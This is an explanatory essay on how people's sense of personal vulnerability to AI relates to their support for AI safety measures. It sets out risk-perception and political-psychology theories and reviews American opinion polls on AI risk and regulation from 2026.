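# Personal vulnerability, public attitudes to AI risk and support for AI safety measures

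## From "AI could harm me" to "AI should be controlled"

Public attitudes to the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) are people's beliefs about the harm AI may do and their views on what governments and companies should do about it. Political scientists, psychologists and polling firms study them, mostly through surveys. One common explanation of why so many people want AI regulated is personal vulnerability, meaning that they expect AI to hurt them, their work or their children and want protection. This may well be true of some people and some harms, but it is harder to establish than it seems, because there are several steps between feeling in danger and supporting a law.

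In autumn 2026, 86 percent of American adults supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But six weeks later, just after the midterm elections, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan reported that AI came last among the main reasons for people's votes, at 1 percent (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

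### One person's reasoning

Suppose a payroll clerk learns that her employer will start using AI to process timesheets, and she comes to support a law on AI. Written out in full, her reasoning might run like this:

1. AI could cost me my job.
2. Losing it would do me serious harm.
3. I cannot protect myself against this alone.
4. A public measure would reduce the danger at a cost I can accept.
5. So I support the measure.
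6. My support affects how I vote, or what else I do.

Her support does not follow from her exposure alone. If she is a year from retirement and expects a good severance payment, she can think AI will very likely replace her and hardly mind. The argument also needs a premise about how bad losing her job would be for her, which a survey question about likelihood alone will not measure.

A worker who minds being at risk from AI may still see the problem as hers to solve, by retraining or changing employers. She will want a public remedy only if she believes that private ones fall short and that the danger is the government's business. Brody and Sniderman (1977), in *From Life Space to Polling Place*, asked which of their personal problems people consider political. The answer may depend on temperament as much as on hardship. In American survey data from 2016, *Why Some Blame Politics for Their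 Personal Problems* links blaming the political system to feeling little control over one's future. On AI, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a paper for campaigners who want to mobilise the public, that focus-group participants often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

The premise about the measure itself is the most demanding, and a little arithmetic shows why. Let *p* be the clerk's chance of losing her job without the measure and *q* her chance with it. Let *H* be the harm of losing the job and *C* what the measure would cost her, for instance through higher prices. Self-interest gives her a reason to support the measure only if

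(*p* − *q*) × *H* > *C*.

Suppose she puts her chance of losing the job at 20 percent and the loss at $40,000, and thinks the measure would lower that chance to 18 percent. The measure is then worth about $800 to her, or somewhat more if she dislikes risk. If it cost her $1,000, she could reasonably oppose it. A colleague who faces a 60 percent chance of dismissal, and expects it to stay there whatever the government does, gains nothing from the measure. Self-interested support depends on the difference between *p* and *q*, so fear, which raises *p*, doesn't necessarily increase it.

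People also need to believe that existing rules are inadequate. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), an analysis of survey answers, including views of European Union rules, treats this judgment as a main source of support for legal requirements. Someone who thinks the rules are too weak may still doubt that any regulator would enforce better ones.

The clerk's support for a measure will affect her vote only if the candidates differ on AI, she knows that they do, and she cares more about that difference than about rents or immigration. To sign a petition or call a representative, she must also think the effort is worthwhile.

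The reasoning also does not have to start with personal danger. Her retired neighbour, who has no job to lose, may support the same law because he thinks mass unemployment would be bad for the country. Personal exposure is therefore neither enough to produce support nor necessary for it. How much it contributes, for whom, and through which of the other premises are open questions.

### Four distinctions

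A *personal risk judgment* is a person's estimate of how likely AI is to harm them, and how badly. A *societal risk judgment* is the same estimate for people in general. Researchers can measure both by asking about the same event twice. Fischhoff and colleagues describe a national survey from November 2001 in which Americans estimated the probability of eight risk-related events over the next twelve months, for themselves and for the "average American". The difference between the two estimates is the *personal–societal gap*. In a random sample, the two sets of estimates should have about the same average. If they don't, respondents as a group are placing themselves above or below the norm. A single respondent's gap may be accurate, since a retired carpenter, for example, has less risk of losing a job to AI than most people. The two judgments can also change separately. Tyler and Cook (1984)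 concluded in *The mass media and judgments of risk* that media reports mainly affect the societal judgment.

The second distinction is between *self-interested reasons* for a policy view, which rest on one's own prospects, and *sociotropic reasons*, which rest on the condition of society. The clerk's reason is self-interested if she wants to keep her job and sociotropic if she dreads what unemployment would do to her town. She may well have both, and a pollster who records only that she supports the law cannot tell which reasons she has. A self-interested reason can also rest on a judgment about risk to society. For example, someone who feels personally safe may still fear a general slump because it would shrink his pension. The distinction nearly disappears with human extinction, which would kill the respondent along with everyone else.

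People's opinion on an issue is also distinct from its *salience*, the weight they give it compared with other issues. Measured salience depends heavily on how the question is asked. Lange (2026), in *Nine things on US voters' minds ahead of midterm elections*, reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 42 percent of registered voters called limiting the construction of AI data centers very important or the most important issue. Respondents can call several issues very important, but Buchanan's respondents had to say what drove their vote, and AI ranked below other issues. The questions also differ in subject, since people object to data centers over electricity bills and water use, which have little to do with how AI systems behave.

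Finally, people who express support in a survey may not act on it. Ticking "support" takes a few seconds, while acting takes time or money, or a vote that could have gone to some other cause. What people must give up varies with the occasion, though. On the day of the midterms, voters in 41 local contests could act directly on data centers and similar projects without having to rank AI above the cost of living.

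### What people fear, and what governments could do

Researchers who ask about separate harms use long lists. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026) covers harms including data privacy, mental health, job displacement, disinformation, terrorism and the loss of human agency. The six harms introduced here come up often in public debate and differ in how far a person can deal with them alone.

| Harm | How it could reach one person | What that person can do alone |
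|---|---|---|
| Job loss | An employer gives the work to AI, or never hires | Retrain, save, change occupation |
| Fraud and deepfakes (fake but realistic audio, images or video) | A caller imitates a relative's voice and asks for money | Call the relative back; little against fake images already in circulation |
| Harm to children | A chatbot encourages self-harm or crowds out friends | Set limits at home, with less control elsewhere |
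| Surveillance | Police, employers or companies use AI to track people | Little, where people cannot avoid the cameras or the workplace software |
| Loss of human control | AI systems act in ways that people can no longer correct | Almost nothing |
| Extinction | AI causes the death of everyone | Nothing |

*Existential risk* covers extinction and any equally permanent loss of human control. It is easy to argue that these dangers need a public remedy, since nobody can escape them by retraining, but many people find it hard to picture themselves as victims. A clerk can easily picture losing her job, but the case for a public remedy is harder to make because she can also think of things to do about it herself.

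*Safety measures* are rules or actions meant to reduce harm from AI. Governments could require independent tests before a company releases a system, set safety standards for every developer, or make companies report serious incidents. Liability rules let injured people sue. Lawmakers could also ban particular uses, or slow or halt development of the most powerful systems.

No single measure addresses every fear. At the webinar that Mills covered, the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily said that existing liability law could deal with some specific harms but would be inadequate for existential risk. A lawsuit comes after the injury and needs a surviving plaintiff. Safety testing would not protect the payroll clerk's job, because a system shown not to help build weapons or deceive its users could still do her work. Policies aimed at her problem, such as retraining schemes or rules on AI-related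 layoffs, belong more to labour policy than to AI safety, and Andrew Mamo, a campaign adviser on the same panel, admitted that it is hard to tell when automation has caused a job loss. So if people who fear for their jobs favour safety testing, simple self-protection is a poor explanation. They may want to slow the whole technology down, or they may distrust the companies behind it.

### What each kind of study can show

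In a **poll**, pollsters ask the same questions of a sample of people chosen to resemble the population, to find out how common each answer is. They can ask about different parts of the clerk's reasoning. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, one question was about the threat to human survival, another about the good or harm respondents expected in their day-to-day lives, and a third about the safety standards. The third question included the words "even if it slows down AI development", which matter because they present the measure as having a drawback. A poll does not show why people who gave one answer also gave another.

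Broad questions lose information too. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) criticizes most studies for recording a general sense of risk without establishing what it consists of. Specific questions can also lose information when researchers combine the answers. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) measures societal risk with four items, on unemployment, loss of control over people's lives, the manipulation of voters and existential threats. Someone who fears only for jobs and someone who fears only extinction can have similar combined scores.

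With a **regression on survey data**, researchers estimate how one answer varies with another among people who are otherwise similar. A simple version is

support = *a* + *b* × personal risk + *c* × societal risk + age, income, trust and so on + error.

The number *b* is the expected difference in support between two people who are one point apart on personal risk and match on everything else in the equation. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) fitted a similar equation in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. They asked 14,239 people in seven countries how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, that AI requires regulation, and related the answers to perceived risk, age, education, income, ideology, trust and knowledge of AI. Their risk question was about "human society", so the regression provides little evidence about perceived personal risk.

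A positive *b* has more than one possible explanation. Fear may lead people to support regulation, people who already want regulation may overstate the danger, or a general distrust of technology companies may raise both answers. On the other hand, if losing her own job would make the clerk more worried about society, and that worry makes her want a law, an equation that holds societal worry constant will miss part of the effect of her personal danger.

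A **survey experiment** uses random assignment to test for cause. Researchers might show a random half of a sample an article about AI replacing payroll staff, show the other half an article about something else, and then ask everyone about a law requiring safety testing. Because the two groups differ only by chance, a difference in their average answers that is too large to be chance can be attributed to the article. However, reading an article is a weak substitute for months of worry about a mortgage. Researchers also need to check whether the article changed readers' judgments of their own risk. If it did not, they cannot tell from unchanged policy views whether fear leads to support. If readers did become more afraid and still did not want the law, one of the later premises is probably missing.

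Message tests look similar but measure only how compelling people find each message compared with the others. Trippenbach and colleagues showed Americans four of eighteen messages at a time and asked them to pick the most and least compelling. Each person did this fifteen times. The resulting ranking doesn't show whether even the top message would change anyone's opinion.

In a **conjoint experiment**, people choose between proposals whose features vary at random, which shows how much each feature matters. Lundgren and Tallberg gave each respondent nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal aimed at either safety or innovation, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. The researchers then calculated how often people chose proposals with each feature. A figure of 50 percent means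 the feature made no difference.

These percentages understate respondents' preferences because both proposals had the same aim in about 43 percent of the pairs, which pulls the result towards 50. If respondents picked safety 70 percent of the time when the aims differed, safety proposals would win 0.43 × 50 + 0.57 × 70, or about 61 percent, of their contests overall. A more important limit for the present question is that the experiment randomizes what the proposals contain, but not how threatened respondents feel. When researchers split the sample by expected personal effect, as Lundgren and Tallberg also do, they are comparing different kinds of people, and the results are as ambiguous as those of a regression.

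A **focus group** is a guided conversation among a handful of participants. It is the best of these methods for finding a premise that nobody thought to put in a questionnaire. Mills recounts that when Buchanan's participants heard that data centers help to power GPS navigation and Netflix, some replied that those services already worked fine and asked why more data centers should be built. Their objection was about benefit, and a pollster asking only about danger would have missed it. But participants influence one another and the groups are small, so a moderator who hears the same remark in two groups out of five cannot tell whether 5 or 50 percent of the public would agree with it.

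## Theories of when personal danger changes political opinion

Most theories about fear and politics are older than the debate about AI, and researchers first tested them on nuclear power, crime, smoking or unemployment. Some explain how the payroll clerk comes to feel in danger, and others explain what she does about the feeling. Several imply that her own danger hardly affects her politics.

### How people judge a danger

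*Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987) reviewed studies in which people rated hazards, from bicycles to nerve gas, on qualities such as whether exposure is voluntary and whether the effects are delayed. Many of these ratings were correlated, and two broad dimensions captured most of the pattern. The first, dread, combines fear with lack of control, catastrophic potential and an unfair spread of risks and benefits. The second, unfamiliarity, is high for new hazards whose effects nobody can observe or science does not yet understand. The more dread a hazard aroused, the more strictly people wanted governments to regulate it. Experts' judgments of risk followed expected deaths much more closely than the public's did. Members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of thirty activities and technologies, while experts ranked it twentieth.

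AI could fall almost anywhere on these dimensions, depending on what people have in mind. A chatbot that helps with homework is familiar and voluntary, so it should arouse little dread, whereas an AI system that nobody can control would score high on nearly every quality. People should therefore want strict rules for such a system even if they think the danger is remote and never picture themselves as its victims. But Slovic's correlations mostly compare average ratings of different hazards. People on average dread nuclear power more than bicycles and want more regulation of it. This does not show that individuals who dread nuclear power more than others do also want stricter rules for it.

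Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one experiment, participants heard a list of men's and women's names in which one sex had the more famous names but slightly fewer of them. Of the 99 people who then judged which sex had more names, 80 wrongly chose the one with the more famous names. By the same mechanism, one widely reported suicide of a teenager who had confided in a chatbot can raise people's estimates of how often such things happen. Extinction should seem less likely than the evidence warrants, because there are no examples of it to recall. Trippenbach and colleagues therefore advise campaigners to talk about harms that have already occurred. Films such as *The Terminator* supply images of AI out of control, but in their view these leave audiences thinking of superhero villains.

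People may see vivid examples of harm to others and still feel confident about their own prospects. Weinstein (1980), in *Unrealistic Optimism About Future Life Events*, asked 258 students to compare their own chances of 42 events with those of their classmates. On average, they thought they were less likely to suffer misfortunes and more likely to enjoy good fortune, which cannot be true of the whole group. They were especially optimistic about misfortunes they thought people could control and those they associated with a particular type of victim. In a second study, students read other students' reasons for expecting good prospects. They became less optimistic, though still not realistic, which suggests that people know their own advantages and forget that others have some too.

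An accountant who thinks of AI's victims as call-centre workers, and trusts herself to learn new tools, meets both conditions for optimism about her job. Fraud also has a stereotypical victim, the gullible pensioner. If Weinstein was right, the gap between perceived personal and societal risk should be wide for harms such as job loss and fraud, and narrow for loss of human control or extinction, where no one can claim a special advantage.

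Ford (2026) points out in *Substance or Spectacle?* that a good way to test what causes the gap is to see how it changes as workers get to know AI. If workers feel safe only because they can't vividly picture AI doing their own tasks, daily use should make this easier to picture and the gap should shrink. If they are looking for reassurance, they will welcome every mistake they see the system make as evidence that it cannot replace them, and the gap should widen. Ford's third possibility is that optimism about oneself is a fixed disposition, in which case using AI should not change the gap.

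### Fear for other people

In *The Third-Person Effect in Communication*, which gave the effect its name, Davison (1983) proposed that people generally think the media influence others more than themselves, and that they sometimes act on this belief. His first example came from the Second World War, when Japanese aircraft dropped leaflets on Iwo Jima urging Black American soldiers not to risk their lives for white men. The army withdrew the unit the next day. Davison knew of no evidence that the leaflets had influenced the soldiers, and their white officers had apparently acted on the effect they expected. His own experiments were small, but later surveys found the same pattern. In *The third-person effect and attitudes toward freedom of expression*, 93.1 percent of respondents thought that a variety of media messages would affect them less than other people. The larger the difference they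 saw, the more they favoured restrictions on expression.

That last result is easy to misread, because the difference is one rating subtracted from another and either rating could explain the result. Suppose Ann rates the danger of deepfakes at 9 out of 10 for other people and 8 for herself, while Ben gives 5 and 1. Ben sees the larger difference, but if fear for others is what makes people want restrictions, Ann will want them more. *Is the Third-Person Effect Real?* (Chung and Moon, 2016) reanalysed 13 earlier studies with 6,414 participants in all, and then data on another 692 people. The effect that people presumed on others predicted their attitudes to censorship better than the difference did. Harm that people expect to suffer themselves seems to add little. The communication researcher Jinguang Zhang describes perceived harm to others, but not to oneself, as the robust predictor in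 this literature.

A person who feels entirely safe from AI could therefore be among the strongest supporters of controlling it. The theory fits best when AI harms people by persuading them, as with disinformation or chatbots that lonely teenagers come to depend on. It fits job loss less well, because losing a job does not depend on how easily a worker is persuaded.

People who fear for others do not always want the government to step in. Yang and Horning (2020), in *Reluctant to Share*, surveyed 335 people about fake news on social media. Respondents considered it undesirable and thought it influenced others more than themselves, yet they did not support government censorship. They may have disliked censorship itself. A rule requiring companies to test their AI systems restricts speech much less, so the same people might well accept it.

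The *impersonal impact hypothesis* concerns where people's fears for others come from. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether news reports affect people's sense of risk. Tyler and Cook reconciled the findings by proposing that the media mainly change how people judge risks to society, rather than risks to themselves, and their three studies supported this. A plausible reason is that people have other evidence about their own lives. A clerk knows her employer and her bank balance first-hand, but she has to learn about the national labour market from the news.

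A year of alarming reports about AI should then raise people's estimates of the risk to society, leave most estimates of personal risk unchanged, and so widen the gap between the two. Support for safety measures could grow without anyone feeling more endangered. The availability heuristic gives no reason to expect this division, since a story that comes easily to mind could also make people more worried about themselves. Under either theory, a colleague's dismissal should affect a worker's estimate of her own risk.

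### From feeling threatened to wanting a remedy

Protection motivation theory, which the psychologist Ronald Rogers proposed in 1975 and later revised, explains when frightened people protect themselves. In the revised version a person makes four judgments:

1. how severe the harm would be;
2. how vulnerable she is to it;
3. whether a particular response would work;
4. whether she could carry that response out.

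People who think a harm is severe and likely may deny the danger or give in to it if they see no response that works or doubt that they could manage it. In *Protection Motivation and Self-Efficacy*, Maddux and Rogers (1983) gave student smokers texts that varied these judgments, and found that confidence in being able to quit independently affected their intentions. In *Prediction and Intervention in Health-Related Behavior*, Milne, Sheeran and Orbell (2000) pooled studies of health behaviour and found that people's judgments of whether a response would work and whether they could manage it predicted their intentions better than their judgments of how severe and likely the harm was.

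Unlike quitting smoking, passing a law requires many people to act together. In politics, the third judgment is therefore whether a safety measure would reduce the danger, and the fourth is whether people like the clerk could get the government to adopt and enforce it. Extinction is as severe as a danger can be, but people may rate their chance of getting a measure adopted and enforced as close to zero. A frightening message should therefore do little for support unless it also describes a remedy that the audience believes in. The clerk can also respond to job loss in other ways, so a convincing advertisement for retraining could make her less interested in a law.

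Many people would choose the private remedy in any case. Brody and Sniderman observed that most people worry far more about bills, work and children than about the large issues facing the country. *Coping: The Ethic of Self-Reliance*, their companion article of the same year, used national survey answers to argue that many Americans think they should deal with their personal problems themselves. This may be why such worries don't dominate elections. Someone with this attitude may already be realistic about her danger, so trying to correct over-optimism would not change her political opinion.

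On this view, people who expect AI to take their jobs should make few political demands until they come to believe the cause is shared, for example after layoffs across a whole industry. Parents may likewise see a child's attachment to a chatbot as a family matter. Self-reliance should matter least for loss of human control and extinction, because there is nothing sensible people can do about them on their own.

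### What a measure is worth to one person

Even someone who does look to the government may have little to gain from a particular law. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the clerk has a 0.5 percent chance each year of losing $12,000 to a caller who uses AI to imitate her son's voice. A law that obliged AI companies to prevent the copying of voices without consent would halve that chance. On average it would save her

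(0.005 − 0.0025) × $12,000 = $30 a year.

If the companies passed on their costs by charging her $10 more a year, she would be $20 better off with the law. If they charged her $50 more, she would be $20 worse off.

This leaves out her dislike of risk, which makes the law worth a little more to her. If she owns $60,000 and each halving of her wealth would hurt her equally, she would pay up to about $33 a year for the law instead of $30. Her dislike of risk matters much more when she could lose most of what she has. If the caller could cheat her out of $48,000, the law would save her $120 a year on average, and she would pay up to about $240 a year for it.

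She also has to consider how likely her support is to change the outcome. If a law would leave her $20 a year better off, and a letter to her representative had a one in 100,000 chance of deciding whether it passed, the letter would be worth an average of a fiftieth of a cent a year to her. Self-interest gives her almost no reason to write it, and little reason to work out whether the law would benefit her.

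Small stakes of this kind may be one reason political scientists so often find that self-interest has little effect on policy opinions. *Self-Interest vs. Symbolic Politics in Policy Attitudes and Presidential Voting* (Sears, Lau and colleagues, 1980) studied American views on unemployment, national health insurance, law and order, and busing schoolchildren to integrate schools. Respondents' personal stakes had very little effect on which policies they preferred or how they voted. Their party, ideology and racial attitudes mattered far more. The paper calls these *symbolic attitudes*, long-standing loyalties and dislikes that an issue triggers whether or not it affects the person's own life. *Self-Interest, Symbolic Attitudes, and Support for Public Policy* (2009) reports the same contrast in surveys from 1972 to 2004 on health insurance and guaranteed jobs.

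Sears and Funk (1991) reviewed this research in *The Role of Self-Interest in Social and Political Attitudes* and found exceptions where the stakes were large and clear. California's Proposition 13, a 1978 ballot measure that cut property taxes, appealed more to homeowners than to renters. Smokers likewise oppose cigarette taxes more than other people do. In both cases, people could see on a bill or price tag what they stood to gain or lose.

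Few people can do that with AI. An illustrator whose clients have switched to image generators perhaps can, and so can a family living beside a planned data center. The symbolic account implies that everyone else's views on AI rules will follow older attitudes, such as distrust of large companies or of government regulation, and will increasingly follow party loyalty if the parties take opposite sides.

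Some researchers think that this literature underrates self-interest. *We Like to Think People Vote Against Their Self-Interest*, ProSocial World's account of a book on the subject, cites a large American dataset. Over half of the unemployed wanted more spending on unemployment benefits, compared with around a quarter of full-time workers. Roughly three quarters of the unemployed, but less than half of full-time workers, thought the government was responsible for giving the unemployed a decent standard of living.

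Both sides can be right about their own figures, because a large effect on a small group changes overall opinion only slightly. If 5 percent of adults are out of work and they are 27 percentage points more likely than everyone else to want higher benefits, this raises support in the whole population by less than one and a half points. Controlling for party can also hide the effect of self-interest if being poor helps make someone a Democrat. *Hands Off My Obamacare* (2020) raises the possibility that people answer surveys according to their values when their answers have no consequences for them, and that their interests count for more once they have to buy insurance or pay a fine.

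The unemployed also fit a theory, popular among political economists, that people at risk demand insurance from the state. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) divide it into two steps in *Rage Against the Machine?*. New technology first makes workers think that their jobs or incomes are less secure, and the insecure workers then want policies that would reduce their losses. In this theory, self-interest shapes the opinions of people who might lose something as well as the much smaller number who already have.

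The survey evidence that Haslberger and colleagues review partly supports the theory. Most studies find that people more exposed to automation support unemployment benefits or redistribution more, though some find no difference. The results are mostly similar whether researchers ask workers about their fears or score occupations by how routine the tasks are. A handful of studies find that exposed people also support retraining and similar programmes more, while others find that they support them no more than other people do, or less. Experiments on automation and AI support the theory less strongly than surveys do.

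Wanting insurance against job loss is also different from wanting AI safety measures. In the formula for the clerk's self-interest, (*p* − *q*) × *H* > *C*, an unemployment benefit reduces *H*, the harm of losing her job, but not her chance of losing it. A generous benefit would even weaken her selfish reason for wanting to slow AI down. Workers may also blame their losses on something other than AI. Haslberger and colleagues mention research in which people blame trade or immigration for damage done by technology, and several studies find that the people technology hurts most are more likely to support the populist right. Personal danger from AI could therefore change how people vote without creating any demand for rules on AI.

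Haslberger and colleagues contrast the insurance theory with a sociotropic model, in which people who find AI useful and feel secure may still expect it to hurt others and want the state to help those affected. One reason is sympathy, since people support benefits they never expect to claim if they think the recipients deserve them. Another is that widespread poverty is unpleasant for well-off people too. For example, fear of crime makes rich people in very unequal regions more favourable to redistribution than rich people elsewhere. Under both models, trying AI at work could increase people's support for social policy, so a rise in support alone doesn't show which model is correct.

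### Extinction and one's own death

Suppose the clerk would pay $100 to lower her chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. A safety measure that cut the risk of extinction this year from 0.1 to 0.09 percent would lower her chance of dying by 1 in 10,000, so at the same rate it would be worth $1,000 to her. A new crash barrier on her way to work that lowered her chance of dying by the same amount would also be worth $1,000. If she counts only what happens to herself, extinction is hardly worse than her own death in a crash, except perhaps that her last weeks might be more frightening. An 85-year-old who reasoned this way would have almost no objection to extinction in 2060, because they would probably be dead by then anyway.

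People who think extinction far worse than their own death must be thinking of others, whether their children, strangers or generations to come. They need only care about others very slightly, since someone who cared about each of the world's roughly 8 billion people one-millionth as much as about herself would give their deaths together 8,000 times the weight of her own. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) surveyed 2,507 people in Britain and the United States about human extinction for *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. Participants wanted humanity to prevent extinction, but they did not generally consider it uniquely bad compared with a disaster that killed nearly everyone and left survivors to rebuild. They seemed to be thinking mainly of the people who would die, and more of them saw extinction as uniquely bad when prompted to consider the long-term consequences.

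A survey answer such as "I am worried that AI will cause human extinction" is thus poor evidence of self-interest.

Terror management theory gives a reason to expect that warnings of extinction will backfire. Greenberg, Pyszczynski and Solomon, who developed it in the 1980s, argued that awareness of death could overwhelm people with anxiety, which they control by holding on to their culture's values and their self-esteem. In the theory's best-known experiment, which Rosenblatt and colleagues published in 1989, 22 municipal court judges in Arizona set bail in an invented prostitution case. Judges who had first answered questions about their own death set an average of $455, compared with $50 for the others. Trippenbach and colleagues apply the theory to AI, and expect a message as bold as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" to catch people's attention but then make most of them dismiss it.

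The experiments behind the theory have not held up well. *Two Decades of Terror Management Theory* (Burke, Martens and Faucher, 2010) pooled 277 of them and found a moderate average effect, but such an average is too high if journals seldom publish experiments that find no effect. *Many Labs 4* (Klein and colleagues, 2022) repeated a 1994 experiment in 17 laboratories. In the original, thinking about death made American students favour the writer of a pro-American essay more strongly over a critic of the country. The repeat, with 1,550 participants, found no such effect, whether or not the original researchers had advised on the procedure. Defenders of the theory disputed which laboratories' data should count.

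The failure bears only indirectly on AI, because the students were judging essays about America, not warnings. People may still avoid messages about extinction, as they avoid talking about death with relatives who have cancer. But Trippenbach and colleagues themselves list *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, among the films that mobilized the public. They say it worked because its audience had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many had lived through the Second World War. If so, reminders of mass death can rouse people who find the danger easy to imagine, and if warnings about AI fail, it may be because the danger is unfamiliar rather than because it is deadly.

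### Rival predictions

Several of these theories could be true at once, for different people or different harms, but they predict different results in the situations below.

| Situation | One prediction | Rival prediction |
|---|---|---|
| News reports of harm from AI multiply | Availability: people judge the risk higher for themselves as well as for society | Impersonal impact: mainly societal risk judgments rise |
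| Workers start using AI every day | Availability: the personal–societal gap shrinks | Fixed optimism: the gap stays the same. Self-reassurance: it widens |
| Two people see the same risk to society, but only one feels in personal danger | Insurance: the endangered person wants more protection from the state | Symbolic attitudes: party and ideology matter far more than the danger |
| Ann fears greatly for others and for herself; Ben fears moderately, and only for others | Presumed effect on others: Ann wants restrictions more | Self–other difference: Ben wants them more |
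| Workers expect AI to take their jobs | Insurance: they want unemployment benefits | Self-reliance: they retrain or save, and ask little of the government |
| A message frightens people and offers no remedy | Dread: they want stricter regulation | Protection motivation: their views hardly change, or they deny the danger |
| A message warns that AI could kill everyone | Concern for others: support for safety measures rises | Terror management: people dismiss the message and hold on to their existing views |
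| Old people consider extinction several decades away | Self-interest: they care very little | Concern for others: they care about as much as the young |

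## Opinion polls on what people fear and which measures they support

### The American polls of autumn 2026

In a Quinnipiac University Poll published on September 30, 2026, 73 percent of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", including 38 percent who were very concerned. When asked to choose which worried them more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents. More than a third may fear the agents, because respondents who fear both could choose only one. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), an article on another September poll, reports that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

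Most people also thought AI was developing too fast. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) surveyed 2,140 adults between September 24 and 28, using a panel that the research organization NORC recruits by random sampling. Sixty-four percent said development was too fast, 8 percent said it was too slow, and about a quarter said the pace was right. When Quinnipiac offered four options for what American AI companies should do, 47 percent chose slowing down and 30 percent chose stopping development of powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated. In early October, 66 percent wanted more regulation of AI and 12 percent wanted less, according to *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) from Navigator Research, a progressive polling project.

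*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports more results from the AP-NORC poll. About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Only about half said this about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the reporters that his main concern was the loss of jobs, including his own, which is both a self-interested and a sociotropic worry.

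### Which harms people name

Poll results are most consistent on jobs. In February 2026, 63 percent of Americans told YouGov (2026) that AI would reduce the number of jobs in the country. CBS News (2026) found 65 percent in May, and about seven in ten gave a similar answer to the Quinnipiac University Poll in March. These questions are about the national labour market, so the answers are societal risk judgments and do not show how many people expect to lose their own jobs. Voters were more worried about privacy than jobs in a Fox News poll that Balara (2026) reported in April. In that poll, 63 percent thought AI hurt privacy and 13 percent thought it helped, compared with 56 and 21 percent for job creation.

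The fear that ranks first in a poll depends on the options offered. Navigator asked respondents to pick their top two concerns from a set of broad categories. Safety and security came first with 44 percent, ahead of the economy and society with 35 percent each. But the safety and security category combined cyberattacks, scams, dangerous weapons and AI threatening humanity, so it grouped people who fear scams with people who fear extinction. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a poll that included electricity among the options. In that poll, 29 percent were most concerned about higher electricity costs, 24 percent about blackouts and 21 percent about job loss.

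People also have different things in mind when a pollster says "AI". When the Pew Research Center (2026) asked people in February 2026 what kind of AI they thought of first, 29 percent named chatbots, 8 percent robots and science fiction, and 1 percent work or jobs. Answers to a general question about the risks of AI therefore partly reflect views of chatbots. Someone who thinks of a chatbot that helps with homework can call the risks modest and still fear a system that nobody controls.

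Many people distrust the industry as well. Quinnipiac found in September that 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In the CBS poll of May, 78 percent thought the companies were trying to replace human workers, and 78 percent thought they wanted more power for themselves, although 71 percent thought they were trying to make scientific and medical advances. This distrust could lead people to support regulation even if they feel no danger from AI.

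Many people also doubt the government. In a January 2026 Fox News poll, 63 percent of registered voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. Such doubts ought to lower support for regulation, but support is very high. The way pollsters describe the regulator may partly explain this. Quinnipiac's 86 percent supported *independent* safety standards. When Navigator asked people to choose up to three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI, 48 percent chose independent experts from outside both government and the industry, 33 percent a new federal agency and 21 percent AI companies.

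### Which figures show a trend

Americans seem to have grown more worried about AI over the past decade. When Monmouth University asked people whether they were worried that AI could one day threaten the existence of the human race, 44 percent were very or somewhat worried in 2015 and 55 percent in January 2023. But pollsters seldom repeat a question for that long. Our World in Data, a website that publishes long-run statistics, says that comparable opinion data on AI is rare. It relies on two recurring YouGov surveys, one about workers' fear of automation and one about whether robots will surpass human intelligence.

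Each series below repeats a question, at least over a short period. The Gallup (2026) figures are for people who think AI does more harm than good. Quinnipiac asks more narrowly about harm and good in people's day-to-day lives. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported the rise between Quinnipiac's first two readings.

| Pollster and answer | Readings |
|---|---|
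| Monmouth: worried that AI could threaten humanity's existence | 44% (2015), 55% (January 2023) |
| Gallup: AI does more harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2025), 39% (2026) |
| Quinnipiac University Poll: more harm than good in daily life | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026), 53% (September 2026) |
| Navigator Research: want more regulation of AI | 60% (December 2025), 66% (October 2026) |
| RealClearPolling, citing Fox News: confident that the government can regulate AI properly | 39% (2023), 36% (January 2026) |

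The trend in Gallup's polls depends heavily on the starting year. Public opinion turned sharply against AI between 2025 and 2026, but it was about as negative in 2026 as it had been in 2023. Quinnipiac's series starts in 2025, when negative views may have been near a low point. The rise in Navigator's figure is probably real but small. If each poll had 1,000 respondents, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about four points.

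Other figures cannot be read as trends because the questions differed. In April 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race", and 46 percent were very or somewhat concerned. A YouGov survey in 2026 put the figure at 41 percent, but it asked about "a technology" rather than AI, which also covers nuclear weapons and engineered viruses. Quinnipiac's 73 percent is not comparable with the 2023 figure either, because a person can think that AI could potentially threaten human survival without being concerned that it will end the human race. Some of the 27-point difference may reflect growing alarm, but the difference in wording makes it impossible to tell how much.

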